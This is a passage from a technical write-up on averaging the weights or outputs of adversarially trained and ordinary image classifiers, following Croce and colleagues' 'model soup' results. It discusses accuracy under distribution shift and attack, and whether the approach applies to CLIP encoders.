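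$$\theta^w = w_1\theta_\infty + w_2\theta_{\infty\to 2} + w_3\theta_{\infty\to 1} + w_4\theta_{\infty\to\text{ordinary}}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Croce and colleagues tried 460 combinations of weights, with each weight between −0.4 and 1.4 in steps of 0.2. A negative weight moves the mixture away from that model. They scored each combination on 1,000 labelled images from each of several test sets. They then picked the combination with the best average over all the test sets, which they called the "single soup", and the best combination for each test set separately.

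The table compares these soups with ensembles, which run several networks and average their output probabilities. The two-network ensemble combines an ordinary classifier with the adversarially trained one.

| Method | Networks run per image | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single soup | 1 | 82.5% | 72.0% | 53.8% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
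| Soup chosen for each test set | 1 | 82.3% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 40.7% | 38.3% |
| Two-network ensemble | 2 | 82.9% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 26.0% |
| Four-network ensemble | 4 | 81.3% | 70.2% | 54.8% | 39.5% | 23.1% |

The single soup matched the ordinary classifier's ImageNet accuracy to within 0.2 points and beat it by 5 to 6 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. It kept most of the advantage on drawings that adversarial training gives these classifiers.

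Choosing a soup for each test set helped most on cue-conflict images, raising accuracy from 38.5% with the single soup to 67.0%. Among the test sets in the table, the largest gain was 4 points, on ImageNet-A. The soups chosen for renditions and sketches each beat the adversarially trained classifier by only 0.6 points. Croce and colleagues' results show a gain of almost 8% over the closest baseline only on cue-conflict images, although they describe gains of that size on other strong shifts such as ImageNet-R too.

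The best weights differed between datasets, consistent with the earlier discussion of shape and texture. On ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, the model fine-tuned on ordinary images had a weight of 0.8 or 1. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the $\ell_\infty$ model mattered most. On cue-conflict images, the ordinary-image model had a weight of −0.4 in all the best soups, the lowest value in the search. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting it reduces the bias towards texture.

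Croce and colleagues found that about 100 labelled images were enough to select a good soup reliably. They set aside 500 images from a test set to measure accuracy and drew random samples of 10 to 500 from the rest to choose the weights, repeating this 50 times for each sample size. A user still has to know which kind of shift to expect and label examples of it.

These results cover clean accuracy under natural shift and do not measure how well the selected soups resist attacks. In separate experiments on ImageNet, Croce and colleagues gradually shifted the weights from those of the $\ell_\infty$ model to those of a version fine-tuned on ordinary images. As they did, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, both smoothly.

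Averaging can increase protection when both models already resist attacks. On ImageNet, mixing the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ models gave the best resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks when the $\ell_\infty$ model's weight was above 1, which moves the mixture past that model and away from the $\ell_2$ model. On CIFAR-10, though, the best averaged model classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack, compared with 47.2% for a model trained against all three at once.

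### Whether the soup results carry over to CLIP

Croce and colleagues began with a model that already resisted attacks, and they write that brief adversarial fine-tuning doesn't work well from an ordinary classifier. Zero-shot CLIP, like an ordinary classifier, hasn't been trained to resist attacks, and researchers usually fine-tune it only briefly.

Results for CLIP itself are mixed. Wang and colleagues report in their supplement that TeCoA, trained on TinyImageNet with attacks of 4/255, kept only 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of the same size. Schlarmann and colleagues obtained 44.3% at that attack size after only two epochs, using a larger model trained on ImageNet. Brief adversarial fine-tuning can therefore give CLIP substantial protection with the right settings, but it is unclear whether the resulting weights stay close enough to the original ones for averaging the two to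 work.

The straight line between an ordinary model and a robust one contains the same models whichever was trained first, so the order of training matters only through its effect on the two end models. Unlike CLIP, Croce and colleagues' ordinary model had first been adversarially trained for 300 epochs, and its weights may still contain features from that training that help the mixtures resist attacks.

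The likely benefit of averaging also differs. Adversarial training made Croce and colleagues' ImageNet classifier more accurate on sketches, so the robust model's weights helped under distribution shift. The original CLIP is more accurate on sketches and renditions than the adversarially fine-tuned version, so an averaged encoder would have to regain that accuracy from the model that has no protection against adversarial attacks.

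### Mixing the outputs instead

Averaging two models' predictions, rather than their weights, doesn't require the weights to be compatible. Croce and colleagues' ensemble, which averages the predictions of two independently trained classifiers, was 6.3 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet-R and 2.9 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, but 2 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher. Wortsman and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of zero-shot and fine-tuned models can reduce the trade-off between ImageNet and shifted accuracy. Neither group reports how such ensembles perform under attack.

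A simple calculation shows when a mixture keeps its protection. Let the robust model have weight $w$ and the ordinary model $1-w$:

$$q = w\,p_{\text{robust}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose that for a given image, no allowed attack can reduce the robust model's lead for the correct class, measured in probability, below $m$. In the worst case, the attack makes the ordinary model completely certain of a wrong class. The correct class still wins if

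$$wm > 1-w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \frac{1}{1+m}$$

An image with a lead of 0.5 is safe if the robust model has more than two thirds of the weight. With a lead of 0.2, the robust model needs more than five sixths. Equal weights can't guarantee that any image is safe, because that would require a lead greater than 1, which is impossible.

The same rule determines how much clean accuracy the ordinary model can restore. With a weight of two thirds on the robust model and one third on the ordinary model, the combined prediction can correct the robust model's mistake only when the ordinary model's lead for the correct class is more than twice the robust model's lead for the wrong one. This should happen most often on images where the robust model has low confidence. The robust model also offers the least protection on those images, so using the ordinary model's prediction there would sacrifice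 little robustness.

Zero-shot CLIP and an encoder fine-tuned with TeCoA, FARE or PMG-AFT would be easy to combine in this way, since they share a text encoder and produce probabilities over the same prompts. Running both image encoders would roughly double the computation per image. Low confidence would be a problem here too, because an encoder that spreads its probability over many classes rarely gives its top class a large lead, even when that prediction is correct and hard to change. Lowering the encoder's temperature would enlarge these leads without changing its predictions, but it would also make its errors harder for the other encoder to correct.
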